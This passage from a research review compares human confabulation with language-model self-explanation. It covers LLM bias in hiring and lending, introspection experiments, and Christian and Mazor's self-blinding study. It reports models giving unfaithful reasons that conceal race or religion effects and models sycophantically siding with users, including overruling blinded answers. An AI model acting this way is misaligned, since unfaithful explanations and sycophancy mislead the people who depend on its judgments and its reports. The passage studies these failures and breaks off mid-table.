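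These examples are weaker evidence than the human experiment. Uhlmann and Cohen measured how important people thought each criterion was, and showed that the ratings changed with the man's qualifications. Arcuschin and colleagues chose their examples from flipped decisions, and any two opposite decisions will come with different arguments, even if the decision flipped by chance. Running each application twice without changes, and collecting the cases where the decision flips, would test this. If the reasoning about debt or income changes just as much in those cases, the reframing is how the model defends any decision and is not specific to religion or race.

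The bias can also appear without written arguments. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only "Yes" or "No" in Karvonen and Marks's test with Meta's description, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models gave reasons first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

### Which applicants benefit

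In the experiments with paired applications, Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 gender biases in the six models other than Grok, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. Many of these are the same bias measured in several ways, for example by changing a first name or adding the word "male", so the 43 findings aren't independent. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

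Language models showed the opposite bias in mortgage decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) varied the borrower's race in real loan applications. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially on riskier loans. Language models therefore don't favour minorities in general. These studies differ in their data, prompts and models, so it isn't clear which difference reverses the effect.

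The pattern in hiring differs from the best-known result for people, a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) in which employers responded about 50% more often to résumés with white-sounding names. In lending, D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared the choices of lenders on an Indian platform with those of an automated adviser. They found widespread bias by religion and caste, including a preference for the lender's own group. Claude's preference for minority religions has no obvious parallel in their results.

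But people don't always favour the same group, as Uhlmann and Cohen's women's studies job showed. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job description in their hiring task, so they can't tell whether the models would favour women for every job or only for some. Testing the models with both a police chief job and a women's studies professorship would allow a more direct comparison with Uhlmann and Cohen's results.

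### Fixing the criteria in advance

Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Arcuschin and colleagues tested Uhlmann and Cohen's remedy on a model. A simple test would compare three groups of models on pairs of résumés that differ in name. The first group would write a rubric from the job description alone, listing the criteria, the weight of each and the score needed for an interview, and then apply it to the résumés. The second would write the rubric after seeing the résumé, and the third would decide without one. If committing to criteria first works as it did for people, the gap in decisions between names should be smallest in the first group. The second group's rubrics would also show whether the criteria shift with the candidate, which the published examples can't establish.

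A rubric is likely to be only partly successful. A rule that a credit score above 750 offsets a high debt ratio would have settled Miguel's application regardless of his religion. Such a rule would not have helped Andre, because a lender can give income a fixed weight and still decide that one applicant is lying about his. To prevent that, the rubric would also have to specify when to question a stated income and what proof to request. Résumés leave even more to interpretation. A rubric can award five points for leadership, but someone still has to decide whether supervising a military workshop counts.

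## Whether the human and machine mechanisms match

A loan officer and a language model might both reject an applicant because of his religion and both blame his debts. Giving the same false explanation doesn't mean that they produced it in the same way. At least four processes can lead to one:

- **General theory.** The officer considers why lenders usually reject people and picks debt. She could say the same about a colleague's decision.
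- **Own behaviour.** She looks at the file, sees that she underlined the debts, and concludes that they decided the matter.
- **Partial access.** She correctly remembers feeling uneasy about the application but wrongly attributes the feeling to the debts.
- **Going along.** Her manager asks, "It was the debts, I suppose?" and she agrees.

Any of these processes can also produce a true explanation, and one person may use several at once. The table lists the ones the earlier experiments best support. "Unclear" means the results don't favour any.

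| Subject | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed influences | Stockings: general theory or partial access. Word pairs and job file: general theory. Noise during a film: general theory or going along | Planted hints: unclear. Questions afterwards about the hints: going along |
| Swapped choices | Faces, foods, ratings and opinions: own behaviour, partial access and going along | Choices misstated by the user: going along |
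| Split brains and activations | P.S.: general theory and own behaviour. V.P.: general theory and partial access | Addition: general theory. Injected concepts: partial access |
| Earlier essays and answers | Essays: unclear. Remembered choices: own behaviour | Essays: unclear. Visible answers and temperature: own behaviour. Secret numbers: going along |
| Reported weights and predictions | Homes and films: partial access | Trained preferences and short predictions: partial access. Main reasons and untrained predictions: general theory |
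| Hiring and lending | Shifting criteria: unclear | Omitted race, gender or religion: unclear |

There is some evidence for all four processes in both humans and language models, but the labels are so broad that this doesn't show that the mechanisms match closely. For example, V.P.'s fear and a model's detection of an injected word both count as partial access, though they have little else in common.

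Partial access is also easy to overrate, because a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about what the state does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about a method that Anthropic introduced in 2026. One copy of a model describes an activation pattern in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. Suppose the first copy writes that the pattern responds to words like "sorry" and shows the model deciding to soften bad news. The word "sorry" may be all the second copy needs to rebuild the pattern, so the claim about softening bad news could be false with little or no loss of reward.

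### Mind-reading turned on oneself

Psychologists use "mind-reading" for the everyday ability to work out what people think from what they say and do. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) argues that people learn about their own attitudes by applying this ability to themselves. They can introspect what they see, hear and imagine, but they have to interpret it to find out what they believe or want. The interpretation is fast and unconscious, so they don't notice it.

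Suppose a woman viewing a flat pictures her sofa in it and silently says "too dark". On Carruthers's account, she infers what she thinks of the flat from the picture and the words. In self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes mainly from their outward behaviour, whereas Carruthers thinks they also use private evidence like this.

Some researchers think that people know their own thoughts only by interpreting themselves, as they interpret others. The main support for this view is that people misjudge their own thoughts in ways that directly parallel their mistakes about other people's, according to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011). Some philosophers accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, and may then confabulate, but think that at other times people know their thoughts directly.

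Carruthers replies that confabulating feels just like introspecting, so the feeling of direct knowledge is no evidence for a second method. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, object that the two don't seem alike, because people usually confabulate with little confidence. One participant who had accepted unusually strong electric shocks began his explanation with "Gee, I don't really know". People who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion often say "I don't know" before they offer a reason. The split-brain patient Joe said he didn't know why he had drawn a saw.

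This is a fair objection to Carruthers' argument, but it rests on anecdotes, as Fiala and Nichols acknowledge. Other anecdotes support Carruthers, such as P.S. starting with "Oh, that's simple". In the face experiment, raters found people equally certain whether they were explaining a real choice or a swapped one. In a 2021 study described by Šekrst and Geld, Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to give people misleading feedback about their decisions. Some people were highly confident in incorrect reports, but the feedback misled them less when their internal evidence was strong, so they hadn't invented their reports from nothing.

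The study of homes and films doesn't settle the matter either, although the choosers did better than the observers. Carruthers could answer that the choosers had also heard their own inner speech about kitchens and traffic. They would then have had better evidence than the observers but interpreted it by the same method.

If a model's self-knowledge came only from interpretation, the model should explain its answers no better than another model with the same evidence. That fits the finding that untrained models predicted their own behaviour about as well when the question was about AI agents in general as when it was about themselves. It doesn't obviously fit Llama's advantage in predicting its own short answers. One could say that Llama had private evidence in its activations, but the theory doesn't specify which activations would count as a model's mental images or silent words. Until someone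 specifies that, results like Llama's can't refute the theory.

### Reasons meant for other people

In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019), Mercier and Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. An earlier version of the theory, *Why do humans reason?* (2011), covered only persuasion. People who cooperate need a good reputation, so they benefit from having a presentable reason for what they did, even if that reason didn't cause the action.

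Mercier and Sperber expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce reasons. On their account, people look for reasons that support their own side and offer the first adequate one, since they can improve it if the listener objects. People should be fairer and more demanding when they judge others' reasons. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that the theory covers only how people produce and judge reasons, not inference in general.

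This fits the evaluators who valued whichever qualification their preferred candidate had. But under the theory, a justification can also help cause a choice. Mercier and Sperber write that people without a strong initial preference tend to choose the option that is easiest to justify.

The review *Why reason?* (2018) finds their evolutionary case well made, apart from minor complaints. Dogramaci disagrees in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), arguing that a bias towards your own views only helps you convince others of what you already believe. Being able to make them believe whatever suits you would clearly be useful, but convincing them of your own beliefs can work against you. For example, a villager who convinces her neighbours that she knows where to find food may end up with less of it. Dogramaci also doubts that managing one's reputation is a plausible evolutionary function.

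These objections concern the origin of reasoning, so Mercier and Sperber could be wrong about that and still be right about how people produce reasons today. *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011) raises an objection that matters more for self-explanation. Evans allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument but thinks it later came to support thought. If so, many of the reasons people give may have guided their choices.

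Models have no evolutionary history, but developers train them on people's preferences between replies. If raters favour replies that sound well justified, training will encourage convincing explanations whether or not they are faithful. A model trained this way should defend whatever answer it takes to be its own, giving ordinary reasons at first and better ones only when a user objects. It should also judge an argument more strictly when someone else offers it. Gemma tended not to change an answer it took to be its own, which fits part of this prediction, but nobody asked it for reasons.

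Justifying oneself and deferring to the questioner should lead to different judgments of arguments. Mercier and Sperber report an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments similarly whether or not they trusted the source. A model that merely defers should rate an argument more highly when the user endorses it.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Models differ from people in ways that a transcript doesn't reveal. A model can reread its earlier words exactly, whereas people have to remember theirs. Comșa and Shanahan point out that one model could receive another's conversation and continue as though it had taken part from the start. People can't take over someone else's memory in this way. Exact rereading doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models explain why they had rejected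 an option. In about 32% of the cases where a model said a specific fact was missing, the text contained that fact.

A chain of thought can also help cause the answer, so its closest human counterpart is thinking aloud rather than explaining a finished choice. Šekrst and Geld cite an analysis of 94 studies in which simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking was linked to changes in performance. A theory of how people justify finished decisions may therefore apply to a model's after-the-fact explanations but not to its chain of thought.

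The most important difference is that models learned to explain from human explanations, which is probably why Gemini claimed to have read its poem aloud. People also learn from others what a good explanation sounds like, but they don't learn to talk from billions of pages of other people's explanations.

Similar wording is weak evidence that the human and machine mechanisms match, because a model that learned from human text is likely to sound human either way. Suppose the initial probability of a match is 50%, and a model would sound human 95% of the time if the mechanisms match and 90% of the time if they don't. Finding that the model sounds human raises the probability of a match only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

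A better test is to look for something that imitation wouldn't produce. Šekrst and Geld recall Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to cues in the questioner's posture, and watching him give more correct answers would not have revealed this.

### Repairing a stated reason

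Rastogi's main experiment, from September 2026, intervenes on a model's stated reason for rejecting an option. If the reason is that a fact was missing, Rastogi adds the fact and asks again. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one of them. Its stated reason for ruling out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence from another film's profile, saying that the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence, though the question wasn't about that film.

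Any added sentence might draw attention to an option, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Rastogi added each sentence to the profile of either the rejected option or an option the model hadn't mentioned. Every attempt used a new conversation, so the model couldn't have switched just to be consistent with its earlier explanation. When Rastogi asked again without editing anything, the answer stayed the same in all 1,264 cases.

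Each cell below counts the cases where only one of the two edits made the model choose the edited option. An asterisk marks a result that is significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected option: missing fact or irrelevant sentence | 25 or 7* | 10 or 6 | 32 or 15 |
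| Unmentioned option: missing fact or irrelevant sentence | 17 or 6 | 13 or 4 | 22 or 5* |
| Missing fact: rejected or unmentioned option | 34 or 18 | 15 or 18 | 51 or 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence: rejected or unmentioned option | 19 or 9 | 11 or 9 | 36 or 9* |

With the first three models and four options, the missing fact was about 3.6 times as likely as the irrelevant sentence to be the only edit that worked (25 cases to 7). The effect is small, a net 18 cases out of about 380, and it wasn't significant with the second set of models or with six options. Rastogi had designed the experiment to detect the effect of the fact at an unmentioned option with the first three models and four options, but that effect wasn't significant either. The strongest result was that, with six options, even an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when it was added to the rejected option's profile, an effect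 that doesn't involve the stated reason. The rejected option may have been the runner-up, and so the easiest to move into first place.

Besides the missing fact, the two kinds of sentence also differed in fluency. In the third of cases where their fluency was closest, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.0 and was no longer significant. The sentences with the missing fact named another option in 28.0% of cases, compared with 4.3% for the irrelevant ones, but the effect grew when Rastogi kept only the cases where neither sentence named another option. A new date can also change which option is correct, so some switches may have been sensible responses to new evidence.

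Asking again also produces a second decision, and Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the first one. If the model doesn't switch, that wouldn't prove the reason false, because an option rejected for lacking a date can still be worse than its rival after a date is added. Even switching as predicted wouldn't show introspection, since the model could know from general theory that dates matter in a question about dates.

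### Three views of introspection in models

Some researchers think the job a process does is what matters. Comșa and Shanahan cite a definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who count a system as introspecting if it represents its own current mental states in a way that helps it control its behaviour, which doesn't require a brain. The best support for this functional likeness comes from Atkinson and colleagues, whose accurate models used some of the same internal parts to choose and to report. They switched on only the parts of the new training that mattered most for one task, then tested the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of their behaviour. This shows that a model's explanation can share a cause with its choice, but not that people explain themselves the same way.

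*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues for a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it has a more reliable way to learn about its internal state than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A man who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while he slept can correctly report a fever, but he hasn't introspected. When four models judged their own temperature setting, they did no better than chance and no better than other models judging the same text. This is evidence against introspection about temperature in those models, though the paper acknowledges that larger or specially trained models may do better.

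Comșa and Shanahan take a middle position, rejecting Gemini's story about its poem but accepting its temperature report. They chose temperature partly because it has no direct human equivalent that a model could imitate. They also note that their definition fits accounts on which people understand themselves by applying their theory of other minds to themselves. If Carruthers, who holds such a view, is right about people, it would be odd to deny that a model introspects merely because it interprets evidence about itself.

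The stricter definition is still more useful for deciding whom to trust. But Comșa and Shanahan are right to distinguish a report causally linked to the model's state from one copied from human stories. A deflationary view that treats both as mere text misses this difference. Functional similarity between the human and machine mechanisms is plausible for a few trained abilities but largely untested for ordinary explanations.

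### Experiments that could separate them

One design could test all four processes. A model rejects a loan application, and researchers ask it why, changing one thing at a time:

1. Alter an activation pattern that influenced the decision, such as one for religion, and leave the text unchanged. If the explanation changes to match, the model has at least partial access. As with injected concepts, the researchers should stop the alteration before the explanation begins.
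2. Change "reject" to "approve" in the transcript. If the model defends the approval, it is relying on its visible behaviour.
3. Have the user suggest different reasons. If the explanation follows the suggestion, the model is going along with the questioner.
4. Train a second model on the first one's decisions and ask it to explain them from the same text. If it does equally well, general theory and visible behaviour may be enough.

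*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a version of the fourth test in which a different model learns to predict the original model's responses. It also finds moderate overlap between the parts of a model responsible for detecting injected concepts and those responsible for reporting naturally arising signals, so injection experiments may reveal something about ordinary self-reports.

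If the original model's explanations follow its activations and no outsider can match them with the same resources, they should count as introspection under both functional likeness and the deflationary view. If the second model does just as well, the deflationary view is right about that task. The middle view differs from the deflationary view only when a report is accurate, depends on the model's state and is equally available to an outsider. Supporters of both views agree that this can happen, so that part of their dispute is about what to call it.

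## Instructions to ignore information compared with blinding

A lender who doesn't want Miguel Garcia's religion to affect her decision on his loan can try to ignore it, or she can have a colleague delete it from the application before she reads it, which is called blinding. To ignore it successfully, she has to work out what she would have decided without knowing it. She would also have to work that out to say truthfully whether his religion influenced her. So if people often misjudge what influenced them, they should also find it hard to remove an influence by effort alone.

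### Answering as if one didn't know

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely all along, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had changed their view. When he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, they still overestimated what they would have known.

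Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's database of replications, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 study of 890 people with an effect of *d* = 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. But there is evidence for the bias beyond this one experiment, since a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 across 95 studies.

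Paying people to try harder doesn't reliably help them ignore what they have learned. In *Hindsight bias*, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) had 59 students estimate quantities such as the length of a hundred-mark note, told them the right answers, and later asked them to recall their own estimates. If a student had guessed 15 cm, learned that the answer was 15.9 cm and remembered guessing 15.3 cm, the remembered estimate had moved a third of the way toward the right answer. Offering 25 marks to the three students with the best recall made no significant difference overall. The shift was smaller when students had written down a reason for their original estimate.

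Other results suggest that people can sometimes set knowledge aside. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had 90 people judge how likely various outcomes were. On average, people rated the actual outcome 49.8% likely when they didn't know it, and 58.9% likely when it was on the page and they were told to answer as if they didn't know it. When they then judged the same scenario with the outcome no longer on the page, the average fell to 49.2%, although they had read the outcome moments earlier. Salmen and colleagues think that displaying the outcome implies it is relevant, even when people are told to ignore it. But participants had read about hindsight bias beforehand, so they may simply have lowered their answers to what they thought someone who didn't know the outcome would say.

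*Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) tested 1,001 adults on the games Battleship and Hangman. In some rounds the solution was on the screen, and players earned a bonus for playing as though it wasn't. Other players couldn't spot the pretence. Battleship players needed about 16 clicks whether or not they were pretending, but Hangman players overdid it, guessing 2.8 wrong letters per game when pretending and 1.9 when they really didn't know the word. The lender's task is harder because she has to know what she would have decided about one particular applicant, whereas a Battleship player only has to produce a plausible game to look genuine.

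### Jurors who hear too much

Judges ask jurors for the same kind of effort when they tell them to disregard inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the instruction did not eliminate the evidence's effect on verdicts. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, the legal scholar David Sklansky argues that such instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others. The two conclusions are compatible, because an instruction may weaken the evidence's influence without removing it.

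Some jurors may not want to ignore what they heard. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, used a mock trial whose main evidence was a recorded phone call in which the defendant confessed to two killings. Earlier research had found that many people ignored the call if the judge said the recording was unintelligible, but fewer did if the police had lacked a warrant. An illegal recording is still good evidence of guilt. Guilty votes fell when the judge explained what could happen if courts allowed searches without warrants.

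Dietvorst and Simonsohn conclude that people can often ignore information when they want to. Their conclusion is persuasive for a taped confession, because a juror knows she has heard it and can decide to disregard it. It is less persuasive for a loan applicant's race or religion, because a lender may sincerely want to ignore it and still not notice that it made the applicant's debts look worse.

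### Screens and nameless applications

Blinding keeps information from people so that they don't have to ignore it. The most famous example is the orchestra audition behind a screen. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used records from American orchestras to compare how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

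The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates were very imprecise and that one effect, in the semi-finals, was in the opposite direction. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support the famous claim. In the unadjusted totals, women did relatively worse behind the screen. Goldin and Rouse attributed this to screens encouraging weaker female candidates to audition, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

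Removing names from job applications has also had mixed results. In Gothenburg, Åslund and Skans (2012) found that it helped women and people of non-Western origin get interviews, but only women received more job offers. In a French experiment, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) randomly gave employers résumés with or without names. Employers who received nameless résumés were less likely to interview minority candidates. The firms had volunteered, so they may already have been favouring minorities. Without names, they also couldn't tell when a weakness, such as a gap in employment, belonged to a minority candidate, for whom they might have excused it. In a 2017 Australian government trial, public servants were about 3% more likely to shortlist women, and 3% less likely to shortlist men, when they could see who the applicants were.

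Blinding stopped names from affecting decisions in both France and Australia, but the results are disappointing if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Blinding removes favourable treatment along with unfavourable treatment, and many recent language models favour women and minorities in hiring.

### Sixty-five decisions with and without race and gender

Unlike a lender, a model can decide the same case again with no memory of the applicant's race or gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses this ability to test Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

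Christian and Mazor started with 70 yes-or-no decisions from an Anthropic dataset, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A language model had written the original prompts, and 91% of the sets that should have differed only in race also differed in other wording. For example, the prompts described 60-year-old army recruits as "elderly", "old" or "young" depending on their race and gender. Christian and Mazor dropped five decisions with more basic flaws and wrote a fixed template for each of the other 65. Filling in two genders and four races gave 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". The answers to these are the blinded answers.

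They measured each answer in log-odds:

response = ln [*p*(yes) / *p*(no)]

A response of 0 means that yes and no are equally likely. A positive number means that yes is more likely, and yes was always the better result for the person. The table shows the average distance from a model's blinded response to its response when given the person's race and gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
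|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you hadn't known | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without the details | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of yes to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. But another shift of 3.85 would raise the 98% only to 99.96%, and the answer would be yes in either case. We therefore can't tell from a large average distance how many decisions changed.

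### How the bias shrank while the distance grew

All three simple instructions partly reduced the average bias towards particular groups, though both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women. Yet every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. A hypothetical loan application shows how an instruction can reduce average bias while moving answers further from the blinded ones. Suppose the blinded response is −1, a 27% chance of approval.

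| | Woman | Man | Gap between them | Average distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Told to ignore gender | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The instruction nearly closes the gap, but the model now approves both applicants about 95% of the time. It treats them alike by no longer judging the application as it would if it didn't know their gender. Qwen similarly became more inclined to say yes under all three instructions, as did GPT-4.1 when told to ignore race and gender.

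Averaging can also obscure biases in opposite directions. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing. Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

Some of the added distance may come from changes in wording rather than from race or gender. Each instruction changed the prompt, and for Qwen the researchers also changed the opening words of the reply. The experiments with essays about Putin showed that wording alone can shift a model's answers. A useful control would add "ignore race and gender" to the prompts that mention neither. If the answers shifted just as much, the distance would be weak evidence about the model's ability to ignore information.

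In a more elaborate attempt, shown in the last row of the first table, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the case without race or gender, supplied a correct rewrite as though the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that version. The average group biases were no longer significant. But the original case was still in the context window, and the answers remained far from the blinded ones.

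### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, which would see nothing else from the conversation, but didn't tell them to use it for blinding. The models hardly ever used the tool when they had no instruction to set race and gender aside, or when they were told only not to discriminate. They used it more often with the other two instructions.

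| | Qwen, told to ignore | Qwen, asked what if it hadn't known | GPT-4.1, told to ignore | GPT-4.1, asked what if it hadn't known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queried a copy | 30% | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| Queries that stated race | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries that stated gender | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries with gendered pronouns | 78% | 65% | 33% | 18% |

A query containing "she" reveals gender. GPT-4.1 therefore consulted a properly blinded copy at most about 29% of the time (0.35 × 0.82), and Qwen at most about 7% (0.30 × 0.22). Some queries also left out the question, even though the copy couldn't read the earlier conversation.

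The researchers therefore tested separately whether models would follow a copy's answer if the query had been properly redacted. They wrote the query themselves, showed the model a reply of "yes" or "no", and calculated the overall chance that it would say yes:

*p*(yes) = *p*(copy says yes) × *p*(model says yes after a yes) + *p*(copy says no) × *p*(model says yes after a no)

If the copy says yes 30% of the time, and the model follows it 95% of the time whether it says yes or no, the model will say yes 32% of the time (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32), which is close to the copy's rate. Both models followed the copy in the vast majority of cases. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no significant bias towards any group remained.

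This is strong evidence that a correctly blinded answer helps, but the researchers did the redacting, so it doesn't show that either model could reliably debias itself with the tool. The models may also have followed the copy for reasons unrelated to fairness. The researchers tested both replies in every case, and the models mostly followed even those the copy was unlikely to give. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models tend to side with a source that seems reliable over a user who contradicts it, and the models here may have deferred to the copy for the same reason.

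### When the user is one of the parties

The same approach can reduce sycophancy, where the biasing information is which side the user is on. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about the dishes. Each prompt contained both people's accounts, labelled "my side" and "their side", and asked which side the model would take. Swapping the labels and the order gave 240 prompts.

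Labelling a position as the user's shifted Qwen towards it by an average of 16.10 in log-odds, and GPT-4.1 by 9.34. A shift of 16 is enough to take a model from almost certainly rejecting a position to almost certainly supporting it. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 when it was told to ignore which side was the user's, to answer as if it didn't know, or not to be sycophantic. The first two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person over the user by 5.94.

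Neither model used the copying tool well. Qwen almost never queried a copy, and GPT-4.1 did so most often when nobody had asked it to be impartial. The researchers again supplied the blinded answers themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time (83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't). The figures for Qwen were 94% and 89%, but its overall rate was given as 85%, which can't be an average of those two, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong or cover different cases. Sycophancy fell well below the level reached with any instruction alone, but it remained significant.

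Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes *knowingly* sycophantic, because they overruled a blinded answer more readily when it went against the user. This difference shows that the user's identity still mattered, but not that the models favored the user intentionally. The words "my side" were still in the context window and could have influenced the final answer just as they had before.

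An override still helps someone check an explanation, because they can read the query, the copy's answer and the final answer. If a model says it rejected Miguel's loan because of his debts, but a copy that saw the same debts without his religion approved it, the debts alone are a poor explanation. One override could be due to chance, so it would be worth asking the copy several times.

### Newer models and incomplete redaction

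Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and made both answer in one word. No one seems to have published a repeat of the copying experiment on newer models, whose biases may well be different. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between older and newer generations.

Instructions still fall short in more recent tests. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave 60 Japanese-format résumés to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a ten-point scale, the models scored the same résumé 0.16 points higher under a woman's name. Telling them to disregard name and gender completely reduced the gap by only 0.02, which was not significant. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might do better. *SWAYed by False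 Premises* (2026) reports that an instruction not to be sycophantic made some models more sycophantic and only partly helped Claude Sonnet and Opus. Reasoning before answering doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026), it removed some differences between paired cases but created others about five times as large.

When Hoffstedde and colleagues had software replace the names with a placeholder, the gender gap almost vanished. This was inevitable because the man's and woman's applications were then identical. The test shows that the name was the only cue to gender in these prompts, but not that deleting names is enough for real résumés. Even identical prompts received different scores about 17% of the time, so a single decision can depend partly on chance. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with the placeholder, apparently because the placeholder set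 off a safety filter.

Deleting the name from a résumé doesn't guarantee blinding, because other details can reveal the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups to all but the 100 originals. The 18 models tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Models asked to guess ethnicity and gender were nearly always right, scoring above 0.9 out of 1. Removing the languages reduced Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.97 to 0.13. The added details were strongly stereotypical, so real résumés may reveal less.

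### What carries over from people to models

Instructions to ignore information are unreliable for both people and models, but perhaps for different reasons. A juror may decide that a confession is too important to ignore, and explaining the rule can change her mind. An instruction to a model adds text to the prompt, and that text can shift the model's answers in ways that have little to do with the information it is supposed to ignore.

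Blinding transfers from humans to language models better than instructions to ignore information, because it doesn't depend on how the decision-maker works. With both, it fails when clues to the hidden information remain, and someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant. Deleting an employment gap caused by illness may help an applicant, but deleting only the mention of illness leaves the gap unexplained. Much of the difficult judgement comes before anyone sees an application, as it does when committing to criteria beforehand.

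Only a model can get an answer from an exact copy of itself that hasn't seen the information to be ignored. The lender could give the redacted file to a colleague, but the colleague may be stricter about debts. She could also make a decision from the redacted file herself, write it down and then read the rest. That would record any change of mind, but she would have to do it before learning Miguel's religion, whereas a model can use a blinded copy afterwards.

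Even an exact copy that hasn't seen the conversation keeps everything it learned in training. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes models that use knowledge of later events when asked to make decisions as of a past date. Earlier research had found that this advantage can persist after names are removed. For example, a copy asked in 2026 to judge a bank's plans as of September 2008 may still have information about the crash.

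## Warnings, counter-arguments and training in self-explanation

Blinding, or hiding information from a decision-maker, can make her decision fairer without helping her understand how she made it. A lender who never sees an applicant's religion can't be swayed by it, but she may still misreport how much his debts mattered. She could also read the whole file, reject him partly because he is a Christian, and say so, in which case her explanation would be faithful even though her decision was biased. Reducing bias and making explanations more truthful are therefore separate goals, and readers can easily take an experiment that measures one as evidence for both.

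The table sorts eight methods by what experiments have shown each to do.

| Method | What it involves | Less biased decisions | More truthful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Thinking of reasons for another conclusion | Shown in people | Not shown |
| Teaching about introspection | Reading research on unnoticed influences | Not shown | In people, for general self-ratings only |
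| Accountability | Expecting to justify a decision | Mixed results in people | Not shown |
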